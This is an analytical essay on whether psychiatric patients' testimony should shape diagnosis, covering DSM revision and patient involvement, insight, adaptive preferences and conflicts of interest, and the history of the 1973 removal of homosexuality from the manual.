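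Aftab (2023) replies in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care* that no prominent theorist asks psychiatrists to believe everything. Justice requires them to apply their usual standards to psychiatric patients too. A doctor fails to do this if he attributes a woman's chest pain to anxiety because of her psychiatric record but would investigate the same pain in anyone else.

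Bortolotti (2025), in *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, argues that clinicians should explore a report before they challenge it, and should need better grounds for challenging what people say about their own feelings than for challenging other claims. She discusses video recordings of mental health assessments in British emergency services. In one, a student called Robert said he was miserable and suicidal. The practitioner pointed out that he sometimes smiled, established that he would not have killed himself that night, and suggested there had been a miscommunication. Robert left with advice to visit a self-help website and continue with university counselling. He later returned twice, once because of an overdose. Bortolotti does not claim that such exchanges are common, or that a better conversation would have prevented what followed.

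Doctors can check what the man in the emergency room said about himself far more easily than what Robert said. A suicide attempt leaves physical traces, and a blood test may be better evidence of one than a denial is. The practitioner had little more than Robert's facial expression to set against his account of his mood, and that is weaker evidence than his word. *Determining the scope of epistemic injustice within psychiatry* (2024) proposes centring the concept of epistemic injustice on reports like Robert's, because patients are experts on what their own experience is like.

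The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Kious and colleagues say they know of no psychiatrist who would treat a man with delusions about his ancestry as unreliable about everything else, and Aftab could hardly object to that. They differ mainly over how often clinicians fall short of this standard, and there is too little evidence to settle the question. Kious and colleagues also exclude the DSM from their argument, and allow that a related idea of Fricker's might support involving patients in writing diagnostic categories. Their reasons for doubt do seem weaker there, because a committee has years to compare hundreds of accounts, while an emergency doctor must decide quickly about one person.

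### How the DSM has consulted patients

Before DSM-5, people with a diagnosis had no part in revising the manual unless they were also mental health professionals. For that edition, the APA consulted patient organisations and posted its proposed changes online for comment. Gagné-Julien and Friesen report about 13,000 comments, an unknown share of them from patients. The task force overseeing the revision included one patient representative, James McNulty. The work groups, which assessed the evidence on each set of diagnoses and recommended changes, included none. According to Gagné-Julien and Friesen, the APA justified this by arguing that "patient-subjective data" conflicted with its wish for a scientific and objective process.

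McNulty was a former president of the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), which families of patients founded in 1979. Critics accuse NAMI of conflicts of interest and of failing to represent patients' views. In 2009 a whistleblower from the drug company Pfizer claimed that NAMI had taken money to promote an antipsychotic for children, a use that regulators had not approved. According to a news report that year, McNulty was also paid during his presidency to give talks promoting that use. Gagné-Julien and Friesen doubt that he was well placed to represent patients. Even without such ties, a single representative would have had to speak for people who disagree about whether they are ill.

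Stein and Phillips, who each chaired a group working on the revision, describe what the comments did to the chapter on obsessive-compulsive and related disorders:

| Question | What patients and advocates said | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to add skin-picking and hoarding disorders | Hundreds wanted them in the manual | Added both, having found enough scientific evidence |
| What to call trichotillomania | Some found "mania" pejorative, while others found "hair pulling disorder" too colloquial | Chose "trichotillomania (hair pulling disorder)" |
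| Whether to put hair-pulling and skin-picking next to obsessive-compulsive disorder | Some feared that patients would get the wrong treatment | Put them there, and recommended that the text explain the differences |

On this account, comments influenced the group most where it had no data, as with the name, and otherwise mainly reinforced its conclusions from the literature. Stein and Phillips give no example of a comment that overturned such a conclusion. Autistic self-advocates, who lobbied the work group on autism directly, seem to have achieved more. The people who picked their skin were also asking for a diagnosis, so a committee that listens to testimony will not always reach fewer verdicts of disorder.

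The APA has since moved to continuous revision and in 2022 published an updated text, DSM-5-TR. Anyone may now propose a change at any time, but a proposal must include data on validity, reliability and clinical usefulness, which few patients could assemble without a research team. One patient representative sits on the steering committee, but the committees that review proposals still have none.

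### Tokenism and failure of uptake

More seats for patients might not be enough. Many funders of psychiatric research now require researchers to involve patients, but some of this involvement is tokenism, in which researchers include people for appearance's sake. One peer researcher suspected that the head of a project mainly wanted to be able to point to a visibly trans person on the team. In other cases, people contribute in earnest but nothing comes of it, which Gagné-Julien and Friesen call a failure of uptake. Some patients knowingly accept the role of token. Lori Ross and colleagues interviewed 34 peer researchers and found that many had weighed the harm to themselves against possible benefits for their communities.

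Much of the trouble arises because nobody has decided what the patients are there to do. Friesen, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the impact of participatory research in psychiatry*, quote a researcher who admitted that nobody on the team quite knew why they had a patient or what the patient's role would be. Patients also often join too late, when the team may already have won funding for fixed questions and methods.

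Gagné-Julien and Friesen argue that whom to invite depends on the reason for inviting them. A committee that wants help finding bad assumptions needs people with varied backgrounds and views of mental health, while one that wants legitimacy needs people whom patients' own organisations have chosen. Researchers who complain that experienced participants have become too "professional" to be representative are confusing these two reasons.

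For the DSM, Gagné-Julien and Friesen recommend a committee made up entirely of people with lived experience, and at least two such members on every review committee. They also want the APA to state in advance what power these members have, such as whether they can veto or pause a change. The philosopher Sam Fellowes objects that classification takes knowledge far beyond anyone's own experience, such as how symptoms cluster across many people. This is surely right about some questions, since a woman who has been depressed cannot tell from that alone whether depression and anxiety are separate disorders. Gagné-Julien and Friesen reply that the new members would work alongside the scientists, who would still supply most of that knowledge.

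### Plans for the next edition

On 28 January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers proposing a roadmap for the DSM. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) attributes them to members of its Future DSM Strategic Committee. The committee had been working since May 2024, and an overview in Psychiatric Times (2026) calls its plans the most comprehensive rethinking of psychiatric classification since 1980. The APA is building feedback from clinicians, caregivers and people with lived experience into the process, according to an episode description for its podcast *Mental Health Pathfinders*.

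"Feedback" could mean anything from an online form to a vote. Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026), in *The DSM needs more than revision*, judge that patients' planned role is "largely consultative rather than constitutive". They expect scientific experts to design the manual and patients to comment on it, but think patients should help decide what kind of manual it should be. They acknowledge that the APA has released little information on the subject, so their criticism is partly a prediction. That prediction is reasonable given the record of DSM-5, though the APA could still give patients more power.

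### What would count against the view

The middle view makes the factual claim that inquiry goes better when labelled people take part. If patients sat on the review committees for ten years with full votes and never changed a committee's conclusion, they probably had little to add on those questions. The same result from an online consultation would be much weaker evidence, because a committee free to ignore comments may have ignored good ones. The APA could run a better test by putting patients on some committees and not others, then comparing the criteria the committees produce.

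Participation might also change conclusions without improving them. To tell the difference, researchers would need a measure other than the participants' own approval, such as whether clinicians using the new criteria agree more often or miss fewer people who need help. Stein and Phillips, who favour patient input, concede that there is little data on whether it helps. Friesen and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence that involving patients in studies makes it easier to recruit and keep participants. Patients who helped to analyse interviews about self-care also found new themes, and interviewees may speak more freely to someone who has used the same services. These benefits mostly concern how a study runs and what it covers, and do not show that its conclusions are more often true.

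Friesen and colleagues also warn against resting the case on such results, because patients fought for a place in research as a right, not as a service to researchers. That is a serious reason to include them, and disappointing results could not refute it. But it is a claim about authority, much like Chamberlin's, and anyone who relies on it instead is no longer defending the claim that testimony improves knowledge.

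Supporters could also unintentionally make the view impossible to refute by counting every proposal a committee accepts as a success and every one it rejects as a failure to take testimony seriously. A committee that hears testimony, tests it and rejects it for good reasons has done what the view requires. Outsiders can tell such a rejection from a careless dismissal only if they can read both the testimony and the committee's reasons, and the public cannot read the comments on DSM-5.

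## The view that testimony should be discounted or confined

Some psychiatrists and philosophers would give certain testimony little weight even before testing it, or let it count only on certain questions. They argue that people labelled disordered or irrational may be unable to see their own condition, may have grown used to it, or may benefit from how others classify it. They also argue that classification is a job for scientists, however honest and perceptive the patients are.

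### Insight

Some conditions damage a person's ability to notice that they have them. The clearest cases follow strokes. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, 10 to 18% of acute stroke patients with weakness down one side are completely unaware of it, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. A doctor can check for the weakness by asking the patient to lift the affected arm, so doctors don't treat the patient's denial as a reason to doubt it.

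Rose and Harvey (2024), in *Anosognosia in schizophrenia*, argue that something similar happens in psychosis. They cite estimates that between 50% and 98% of people with schizophrenia do not know they have a mental illness. These estimates assume the diagnosis is correct, so they cannot persuade anyone who disputes it. Tasks with a right answer are better evidence. In one experiment, people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder sorted 64 cards. After each card they said whether they had sorted it correctly and how sure they were, and then learned the answer. Both groups overestimated their accuracy. The people with bipolar disorder changed their confidence in line with the feedback, and their overall judgement of how they had done also followed it. The confidence of those with schizophrenia did not change, and their overall judgement bore no relation to the feedback. Someone who responds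 this way to corrections about cards may well respond the same way to a doctor's corrections.

They also found that participants with schizophrenia who were almost always alone, according to 90 surveys over 30 days, rated themselves more capable of using public transport, banking in person and shopping in stores than participants who went out more. Rose and Harvey compare these reports to delusions. This finding is less convincing, because someone who never takes a bus may still be able to take one.

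This evidence supports a modest conclusion. Healthy people almost always say that they are not ill. If most people with schizophrenia say the same, the statement does little to tell the two groups apart, and a doctor should take little reassurance from it. But it can't be evidence of illness either, because ill people would then have to deny illness more often than healthy people do. (Denial might still help a doctor choose between two illnesses, if patients with one of them usually admit to it. That may be why the DSM-5 lists lack of insight as a feature that supports a diagnosis of schizophrenia.)

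In practice the concept is often used for more than this. In *Removing Compliance*, Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen (2020) examined the scales researchers use to measure insight. On a widely known scale from 1987, a patient who denies having any disorder but takes the medication has a "severe" lack of insight, while one who denies it and refuses the medication has an "extreme" lack. The two patients may believe the same things about themselves, so the scale partly measures obedience. Scott Starson, who admitted to his symptoms and rejected only the word "illness", would have lost points on most of these scales. Curk and colleagues also cite research on mental health tribunals in which some decisions depended on a perceived lack of insight and no other symptom.

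The best reply to the insight argument is that if denial always counts as a symptom, no testimony could ever correct a mistaken verdict. Mrs Justice Theis accepted a version of this reply in an English appeal, *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025). The lower court had held that CT needed to understand his own psychiatric diagnoses and their consequences to have capacity. Mrs Justice Theis held that this was circular and risked leading inevitably to a finding of incapacity. Assessors may still treat a lack of insight as relevant, but according to Mental Health Law Online's report of the case, they must record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's ability to make the decision.

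The insight argument therefore covers a person's denial of being ill and the choices that depend on that denial. It does not cover a woman who agrees that she has schizophrenia but refuses a drug because it makes her too tired to look after her children. Extending the argument to other diagnoses requires separate evidence for each. *Dangerous Liaisons?* describes "diagnostic creep", in which doctors extended the idea from psychosis to other conditions. Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026), in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, now include anorexia nervosa, although they doubt that a single mechanism explains every case.

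Even a diagnosis of psychosis does not reliably show whether a particular patient can make decisions. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* describes British studies in which up to 60% of people admitted to hospital involuntarily lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions, while the rest had it. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* concludes that most people with a severe mental disorder can make adequate decisions about their care.

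Patients' own later judgement would be good evidence for discounting testimony. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* cites a British finding that most patients who regained capacity approved of their treatment in retrospect, even when doctors had overridden their wishes. This is a serious point against Judi Chamberlin's position, because the people who refused treatment later sided with the doctors. However, the British studies also found that insight was the best guide to which psychotic inpatients had capacity. If patients are judged to have regained capacity partly because they have come to agree with their doctors, the way they were selected explains some of the approval. A fairer study would question everyone treated against their will, including those who never regained capacity on the researchers' test, long after they had left hospital.

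### Adaptive preferences

A person can also see her situation clearly but judge it by a standard that the situation has lowered. The philosopher Jon Elster's model for this in *Sour Grapes* (1983) is Aesop's fox, which decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. He calls a preference adaptive when an unconscious process brings what people want into line with what they can get. He distinguishes this from learning through experience, and suggests that adaptation tends to reverse when the lost option becomes available again. A man who has merely adapted to living in the country will want the city again once he can afford it, while a man who has learned that he likes the country will stay.

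Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent but only a few per cent of the widows did. Yet Sen considers widows much more deprived than widowers. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in southern India who did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme reached their village. She concludes that governments measuring people's welfare should ask whether they have certain central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and move about freely, and not only whether they are satisfied.

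Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) against discounting disabled people's testimony in the same way. Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they would not want to be otherwise, and a sceptic can reply that they have made the best of a bad situation. The same reply could have been used to dismiss a gay man in 1960 who said that he was glad to be gay. Barnes accepts that adaptive preferences exist, but she objects that nobody can identify one without first deciding that the person's situation is worse than the alternative. No one calls a tall woman's contentment with her height adaptive, because no one thinks that being tall is a misfortune. Disabled people's testimony is supposed to help settle whether a physical disability is a misfortune, apart from the way society treats disabled people, so a sceptic who dismisses it as adaptive has assumed the answer.

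Barnes's reply works better for disability than for malnutrition. A doctor can weigh the women in Nussbaum's village to see whether they are underfed, and hunger will harm them whatever they think of it. No similar measurement shows that a deaf person's life is going badly. But her reply shows only that calling people's contentment adaptive gives no independent reason to think they are wrong, not that they are right. She also limits her argument to physical disability, so it does not answer the worry that a psychiatric condition may affect a person's judgement of their own condition.

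The argument covers people's satisfaction with lasting conditions or narrow circumstances. It could apply to a man who has spent thirty years on a psychiatric ward and says he wants to stay, so the argument doesn't always favour the professionals. It applies much less to choices people make with real alternatives, and hardly at all to reports of pain. Elster's point about reversal suggests what evidence would justify a discount. If the man on the ward tried a flat for six months, with good support and the right to return, and then wanted to keep it, his earlier contentment was probably adaptive. If most people in his position went back, it probably was not. Such a trial is harder to arrange for a condition that nobody can remove, and the dispute over testimony is sharpest for those conditions.

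### Interest

One reason for caution about patients' testimony is that they can have a large financial stake in a diagnosis, which may determine whether an insurer pays for treatment or a school provides extra help. Johnson (2013), in *"Pure" Science and "Impure" Influences*, notes that patients may want broad diagnostic criteria for this reason. The psychiatrist Richard Balon, in the letter *Patients and Families and DSM Revision Process*, complained that supporters of patient involvement had ignored the conflicts of interest that more stakeholders would bring. He added that Scientologists, whose church campaigns against psychiatry, might also claim to be stakeholders.

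However, not everyone has an interest in the same verdict. A father fighting for custody of his children has a reason to deny a diagnosis, while a student who needs extra time in exams has a reason to seek one. Sometimes people testify against their own interest, which ought to make them more credible, as when a woman argues that her condition is not a disorder, knowing that she could lose her disability benefit if others agree.

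Professionals have interests too. Johnson describes clinicians who want criteria simple enough for a busy practice and researchers whose studies need categories of a particular kind. Some professionals also have ties to companies that sell the treatments. Dan Stein chaired the group that added hoarding and skin-picking to the DSM-5. He and Phillips both disclosed their ties in an article they wrote about it, and Stein's included research grants or consultancy fees from eighteen companies. This doesn't show that the money affected his judgement, just as a patient's need for insurance doesn't show that she is exaggerating.

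*A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry* proposed a stricter rule for experts, under which everyone on the DSM task force would be free of financial ties to industry. A work group that could not find an independent expert could consult one with ties, but that expert would have no vote on revisions. Patients were in a similar position on the DSM-5, where they could comment but had no vote in the work groups. Anyone who thinks patients' stake in the outcome justifies denying them a vote should also accept denying one to experts with industry ties.

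The argument from interest applies to claims about where to draw the line around a diagnosis when something valuable depends on the answer. It is much weaker against descriptions of what living with a condition is like. Researchers could measure how much to discount testimony by changing the stakes, for example by asking people about their symptoms both in an anonymous survey and on a benefit application. If people report many more symptoms on the application, the reports made there deserve less weight. Researchers could test doctors in the same way by checking whether diagnoses rise when an insurer starts to pay for them.

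### The division of labour

Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the DSM's third edition (1980) and had changed his mind about homosexuality in 1973, had a different objection, which would apply even to patients with perfect insight and nothing to gain. *Should Patients and Their Families Contribute to the DSM-V Process?* (Sadler and Fulford, 2004) argued for including patients and families in the next revision. In *Good Idea or Politically Correct Nonsense?*, Spitzer (2004) called the proposal politically correct nonsense.

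He argued that the APA picks committee members for their expertise in psychiatric diagnosis, and that patient organisations could already comment on drafts. He added that patients are also the people most affected by how kidney disease or cancer is classified, but nobody concludes that they should help to write those classifications. Sadler and Fulford had anticipated this comparison. One objection they listed to their own proposal was that it was like asking dialysis patients how to classify kidney failure.

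They answer that psychiatric categories differ from other medical ones. A feature listed in the DSM may be "a prized aspect of the self", a crippling part of an illness, or both. A psychiatrist deciding whether someone's intensity or solitude is a symptom has to ask something like whether it expresses what the patient values, which a kidney specialist never has to ask about failing kidneys. The patient knows things that bear on the answer.

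Spitzer made a stronger point when he asked how anyone would choose the patients, whether an interest in diagnosis would be enough, and whether the APA would have to accept people hostile to psychiatry. He was less convincing when he said that it insulted professionals to suggest that patients must teach them about stigma, because many professionals, he argued, have been ill themselves or have relatives who have. In making that argument, he conceded that personal experience of illness is useful on a committee. The only remaining question is whether people with that experience but no professional qualification should also be members.

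A more careful version of the argument would confine testimony to particular questions without dismissing it. *The Ethical Boundaries of Patient and Advocate Influence on DSM-5* (Johnson, Barrett and Sisti, 2013, *Harvard Review of Psychiatry*) takes this position and discusses three groups that tried to influence the manual. Autism Speaks worried that the autism category would shrink, the National Alliance on Mental Illness supported adding a diagnosis for people at risk of psychosis, and B4U-ACT criticised a wider definition of paedophilia. Johnson and colleagues argue that diagnoses have social effects and contain value judgements, and that patients and advocates know about both from experience, which justifies their influence on those matters, within limits. Gagné-Julien and Friesen explain that the paper also compares such involvement to informed consent, since it lets a community agree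 to the expected social effects of a change before the APA makes it.

Under this division, patients would have a say over whether a name is insulting, and scientists would decide whether two symptoms have the same cause. Many decisions about the DSM involve both kinds of question. Advocates for people with Tourette's disorder, which causes involuntary movements and sounds, asked the DSM-5 group to classify it as a condition of brain development rather than with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorders. They were making a claim about what kind of condition it is, but its classification also affects how other people see those who have it.

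Even decisions that look technical can rest on judgement. A diagnosis of major depression requires five symptoms from a list of nine. According to Aftab's 2026 article in Psychiatric Times, Spitzer explained the number by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." Aftab also reports that the APA set a longer waiting period for diagnosing prolonged grief than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash. He adds that the APA's manual never defines the "dysfunction" that is supposed to distinguish a disorder from other problems, and relies on everyday ideas of what is normal.

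Science also depends on testimony for some of its data. The DSM-IV criteria for compulsive hair-pulling required a feeling of tension before pulling and of pleasure or relief afterwards, and only the people who pull their hair can say whether they have these feelings. Stein and Phillips report that a sizeable minority of people with chronic, distressing hair-pulling did not meet all the criteria.

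The boundary works better for separate questions than for whole diagnoses. Scientists can work out which symptoms occur together and whether they run in families without asking patients what they value. But whether a trait is a disorder, like whether a plant is a weed, is partly a question of value. If patients and advocates should influence the values in a diagnosis, they should also influence whether the trait counts as a disorder, which is the question labelled groups most often want to reopen.

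The American Psychiatric Association now seems to be moving away from Spitzer's position. In 2026 a report carried by the television station KVIA said the association would invite people who have lived with a diagnosis to sit on its committees and help shape how the manual describes it. But another plan seems to confine patients' testimony to data that scientists interpret. On the association's podcast, Nitin Gogtay, a vice chair of the committee planning the next manual, described focus groups that would gather patients' views in a "systematic, standardized, quantifiable way" for scientific analysis.

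Spitzer's assumption that expertise in diagnosis leads to better decisions can be tested. Before publishing a new edition of the DSM, the APA runs field trials to measure how often different clinicians agree when they assess the same patients. Experts and patients could each predict beforehand which draft criteria clinicians will apply consistently. If the experts predicted much better, there would be good reason to leave such questions to them, but if they did no better than the patients, their expertise would not justify keeping patients out of those decisions.

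## Did testimony cause the removal of homosexuality from the psychiatric manual?

Robert Spitzer, who much later dismissed the idea of putting patients on DSM committees, met and listened to gay activists in October 1972 after they took over a conference session in New York. By the following June he had drafted the proposal that took homosexuality off the APA's list of disorders. But psychiatrists were also facing disruptive protests, and some were reading research that contradicted the diagnosis. The same activists often testified, protested and supplied the research, so it is hard to say whether testimony, protest or research changed the manual.

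### The gay people psychiatrists knew

The first DSM (1952) listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second (1968) reclassified it as a sexual deviation. Psychoanalysts, who dominated American psychiatry, mostly traced it to childhood. In an influential 1962 study, Irving Bieber blamed overbearing mothers and distant fathers. He had surveyed 77 psychiatrists for the study, according to EBSCO. Drescher points out in *Out of DSM* (2015) that clinicians drew their conclusions from people who had come for treatment, and that some theories rested on studies of prisoners.

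People usually see a psychiatrist because something is wrong, so a psychiatrist who knew gay men only as patients would find most of them disturbed, whatever gay men in general were like. His heterosexual patients were disturbed too, but he also knew plenty of healthy heterosexual people. He probably knew healthy gay people as well, without realising it. In *Some events leading to the deletion of homosexuality as mental disorder*, Silverstein recalls shocking the chair of the APA's diagnostic committee in 1973 by telling him that 10 to 20% of his colleagues were gay. Gay psychiatrists hid that they were gay because exposure could end their careers, so their colleagues rarely saw the best evidence against the diagnosis.

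### A group that first accepted its label

In the mid-1950s, the main gay organisations would not have corrected the psychiatrists. The Mattachine Society, founded in 1950, and the Daughters of Bilitis, a lesbian group founded in 1955, both welcomed discussion with professionals who thought their members were ill. Anderson-Smith (2018), in *The lasting legacy of Dr Anonymous*, explains that many gay people thought it better to be ill than criminal, and that some hoped for a cure. The Mattachine Society invited Albert Ellis, a therapist who considered homosexuality a phobia, to give talks.

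Opinion shifted towards the end of the decade, when both groups attacked an especially hostile book by the psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the US Army Map Service had fired in 1957, went further at a conference of gay organisations in 1963, where he spoke after Ellis and argued that there was no valid evidence of any illness. Barbara Gittings, who had founded the New York branch of the Daughters of Bilitis, later said that her thinking changed only when Kameny told her plainly that "homosexuality is no sickness".

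This history is a problem for the view that the people judged should have the final say, because a psychiatrist who deferred to these organisations in 1955 would have kept the diagnosis. Some members may have accepted the label only as a tactic. Gittings's change of mind fits standpoint theory, according to which people see past the accepted account of themselves only after reflecting on it. But she changed her mind about how to classify homosexuality, and she did so because of someone else's argument. Her experience gave her better knowledge of simpler matters, such as whether she could work, love and enjoy her life, and psychiatrists could have asked gay people about those at any time.

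### Hooker's study

Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, got to know a group of gay men in the 1940s through a former student, Sam From. According to an obituary that Gregory Herek reproduces in *Evelyn Hooker, Ph.D*, From told her it was her "scientific duty to make a study of people like us". In 1953 she applied for a federal grant to compare gay and heterosexual men who were not patients, and she got it.

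In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*, Hooker (1957) matched each of 30 gay men with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education. Members of the Mattachine Society volunteered and persuaded their friends to join. Most of the heterosexual men came through community organisations. Hooker excluded anyone in therapy, and five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed at a first screening.

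The men took the Rorschach test, in which a person says what he sees in inkblots. Many clinicians thought it the best way to assess a whole personality, and some used it to diagnose homosexuality. Two Rorschach experts rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted), with 3 as the average for the general population. They knew that some of the men were gay but not which ones. A third expert rated the men on two tests in which they made up stories about pictures. He could often tell who was gay, because most of the gay men told at least one openly gay story.

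| Judge | Test | Gay men rated average or better | Heterosexual men rated average or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inkblots | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| B | Inkblots | 22 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Third judge | Stories | 24 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Hooker found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any judge's ratings. She then gave judges A and B the inkblot records in their matched pairs and asked them to pick the gay man's record in each. Judge A was right in 17 of the 30 pairs and judge B in 18.

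Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would get exactly k pairs right with probability C(30, k) / 2³⁰, where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 30. Adding these probabilities from k = 17 to 30 gives about a 29% chance of matching or beating judge A, and adding them from k = 18 to 30 gives about an 18% chance of matching or beating judge B, so neither score is good evidence of skill.

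But thirty pairs are too few to rule out a little skill. A judge who could pick correctly 60% of the time would average 18, which was judge B's score. Both judges were right about the same 12 pairs, which led Hooker to think that some records were easy to identify. This is only weak evidence, because two judges tossing coins would both be right on seven or eight pairs on average.

The adjustment ratings were also imprecise enough that they could have missed a real difference between the groups. Judges A and B gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men. But clinicians were using the same test to find disorder in gay men, and they could not justify doing so while rejecting its evidence that many gay men were well adjusted.

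Hooker wanted to know whether homosexuality is necessarily a symptom of illness, and wrote that to answer this, "all we need is a single case in which the answer is negative." One of her several candidates was a 27-year-old man with a supervisory job in an electronics firm. Both inkblot judges rated him above average and thought he was heterosexual. The third judge said that before the last story he would have bet 85 to 15 that the man was heterosexual, and he called the record proof that a gay man could be normal.

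The study could not show that gay and heterosexual men have equal rates of mental illness. Hooker had removed the visibly disturbed men from both groups, and critics said that men recruited through a gay organisation were probably more content than most. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt any claim about rates, but it does not affect the example of a single well-adjusted gay man. An opponent could still argue that the disorder affected only the man's sexual life and so would not appear in an inkblot test, a possibility Hooker raised herself. His homosexuality would then be the only evidence that he was ill.

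Other researchers soon confirmed her result, but most psychiatrists ignored it. The APA kept the diagnosis when it revised the manual in 1968, eleven years after she published.

### From disruption to a hearing

The protests began at the APA's annual meeting in San Francisco in May 1970. *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (Bayer, 1987) describes activists jeering at Bieber and shouting "torture" at a speaker on aversion therapy, which tries to remove a desire by pairing it with something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. One activist asked the speaker if he had trained at Auschwitz. Afterwards Kent Robinson, a sympathetic psychiatrist, warned the programme chair that activists might disrupt the entire next meeting unless gay people got a panel of their own, and the chair quickly agreed to one.

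The panel, held in Washington in 1971, was titled "Lifestyles of Non-Patient Homosexuals", a criticism of the psychiatrists' samples. Kameny, one of the five gay speakers, told the audience, "We possess ourselves and we speak for ourselves." At the same meeting he seized a microphone during a formal ceremony and declared war on the profession. Activists also threatened to tear down a booth advertising equipment for aversion therapy, and the organisers had it removed. Kameny and another activist asked to have the diagnosis deleted, with little effect.

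The activists were more conciliatory at the 1972 meeting in Dallas. They ran a booth called "Gay, Proud and Healthy", and Kameny and Gittings spoke on a panel with two psychiatrists who supported them. The fifth speaker, Dr. H. Anonymous, wore a rubber mask, a wig and an oversized tuxedo, and used a microphone that distorted his voice. He said that he was a homosexual and a psychiatrist, and that more than 200 others like him were at the meeting. He explained that only people with little to lose would say so openly, and that "if you have little to lose, you won't be listened to."

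The speaker was John Fryer, who did not reveal this publicly until 1994. According to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019), he had to leave his psychiatric training at the University of Pennsylvania when people there discovered that he was gay. Psychiatrists could tell themselves that Kameny was defending himself against an unwelcome truth, but it was harder to think that of a colleague. Fryer later said that a man who had once fired him was among those applauding, a few rows from the front.

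The activists had won this audience through the threat of disruption. Gittings thought it would have taken decades "if gay people had politely waited to be asked."

### Spitzer changes his mind

In October 1972 activists took over a session on aversion therapy at a conference of behaviour therapists in New York. Silverstein, then a graduate student, had told the speaker beforehand that he could talk for 15 minutes. Ronald Gold, who led the protest, had undergone aversion therapy from the age of 13. Spitzer, who was in the audience, was on the APA's Committee on Nomenclature, which was responsible for the list of diagnoses. The interruption annoyed him, but Gold persuaded him to arrange a hearing. Spitzer later said he had never before had personal contact with anyone openly gay. In an interview quoted in Moment's *Keepers of the Diagnostic Keys* (2023), he recalled that "they became human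 people."

On 8 February 1973 Silverstein and Jean O'Leary, another activist, addressed the committee. They brought a written review of the research, including Hooker's study and the surveys of Alfred Kinsey, who had found in the 1940s that sex between men was far more common than psychiatrists believed. They also described how the diagnosis affected people. New York's taxi commission, for example, had required a gay man to have a psychiatric evaluation twice a year to prove he was fit to drive.

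Bayer reports that no one on the committee was an expert on homosexuality and that much of the research was new to them, even though Hooker's paper had come out 16 years earlier. Heinz Lehmann, a committee member, later said he might have voted to keep the diagnosis if he had not heard the committee's discussions, especially the gay speakers. He said that psychiatrists who still supported the diagnosis lacked "key information".

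Spitzer was not yet convinced, and when he and a colleague were writing a discussion paper for the committee, he could not accept the colleague's draft because it favoured deletion. He read criticisms of Bieber's work and studies of how well gay people functioned, and organised a debate at the APA's meeting in Honolulu that May, which drew almost a thousand people. During the meeting, Gold took him to a private gathering of gay psychiatrists without warning anyone. Some of them wanted Spitzer to leave because he could have ruined their careers. He stayed, and heard them tell Gold that the debate had changed their lives. Within a month he had written his proposal.

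The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) reproduces Spitzer's argument. To count as a disorder, a condition must regularly cause distress or regularly go with "some generalized impairment in social effectiveness or functioning". Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality did not qualify. Psychiatrists could keep it in the manual only by counting a failure to function heterosexually as a disorder in itself. He wrote that they would then also have to add celibacy, vegetarianism and male chauvinism.

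Spitzer's test gave first-person testimony a formal role in the diagnosis, because observers mostly have to ask people whether they are distressed. Opponents replied that patients who feel no distress are often the most deeply disturbed, which is again the argument from lack of insight. Spitzer had a partial answer, since observers can check for themselves whether someone holds down a job and keeps friends.

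The word "regularly" is more of a problem because it refers to how often gay people are distressed or impaired, and Hooker's screened sample could not establish that rate. Spitzer wrote only that a "significant proportion" were content.

According to Bayer, Spitzer worked out this definition after he had decided that homosexuality did not belong in the manual. The definition therefore cannot explain why he changed his mind. Still, there is nothing wrong with revising a general rule because it gives the wrong answer in a clear case.

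The APA also applied the new reasoning selectively. Spitzer conceded that some other sexual deviations, such as mild voyeurism, might not meet his criteria for a disorder either. The APA kept them on the list, and the editors explained in a footnote that the category was inconsistent with the new reasoning but that nobody had recommended specific changes.

### The vote and the referendum

Spitzer's proposal went forward as the work of the Committee on Nomenclature, although Bayer found that the committee never formally approved it. Silverstein, however, remembers a vote in favour. The committee's chair, Henry Brill, told the APA's leaders that the members were "completely divided". He thought the social case for the change was good but the medical case was much less clear.

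More senior bodies approved the proposal anyway, and it reached the Board of Trustees on 15 December 1973. Three people spoke against it, including Bieber and the psychoanalyst Charles Socarides. The trustees first voted nine to four in favour, with two abstentions. They then softened the text to say that homosexuality "by itself does not necessarily constitute a psychiatric disorder", and passed it thirteen to none, again with two abstentions. The word "necessarily" appeared in the APA's newspaper the next month but not in the next printing of the manual. The trustees also called for an end to discrimination against gay people and for the repeal of laws against gay sex between consenting adults.

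Socarides and his allies immediately petitioned for a referendum of the whole membership, though they had accused the trustees of letting politics decide a scientific question. Spitzer and Gold wrote a letter urging members to support the trustees, and leading figures in the APA signed it. The letter avoided discussing whether homosexuality was a disorder and argued that overturning a considered decision would embarrass the profession. The National Gay Task Force, which Gold had helped found, paid for the mailing, but the letter did not mention this.

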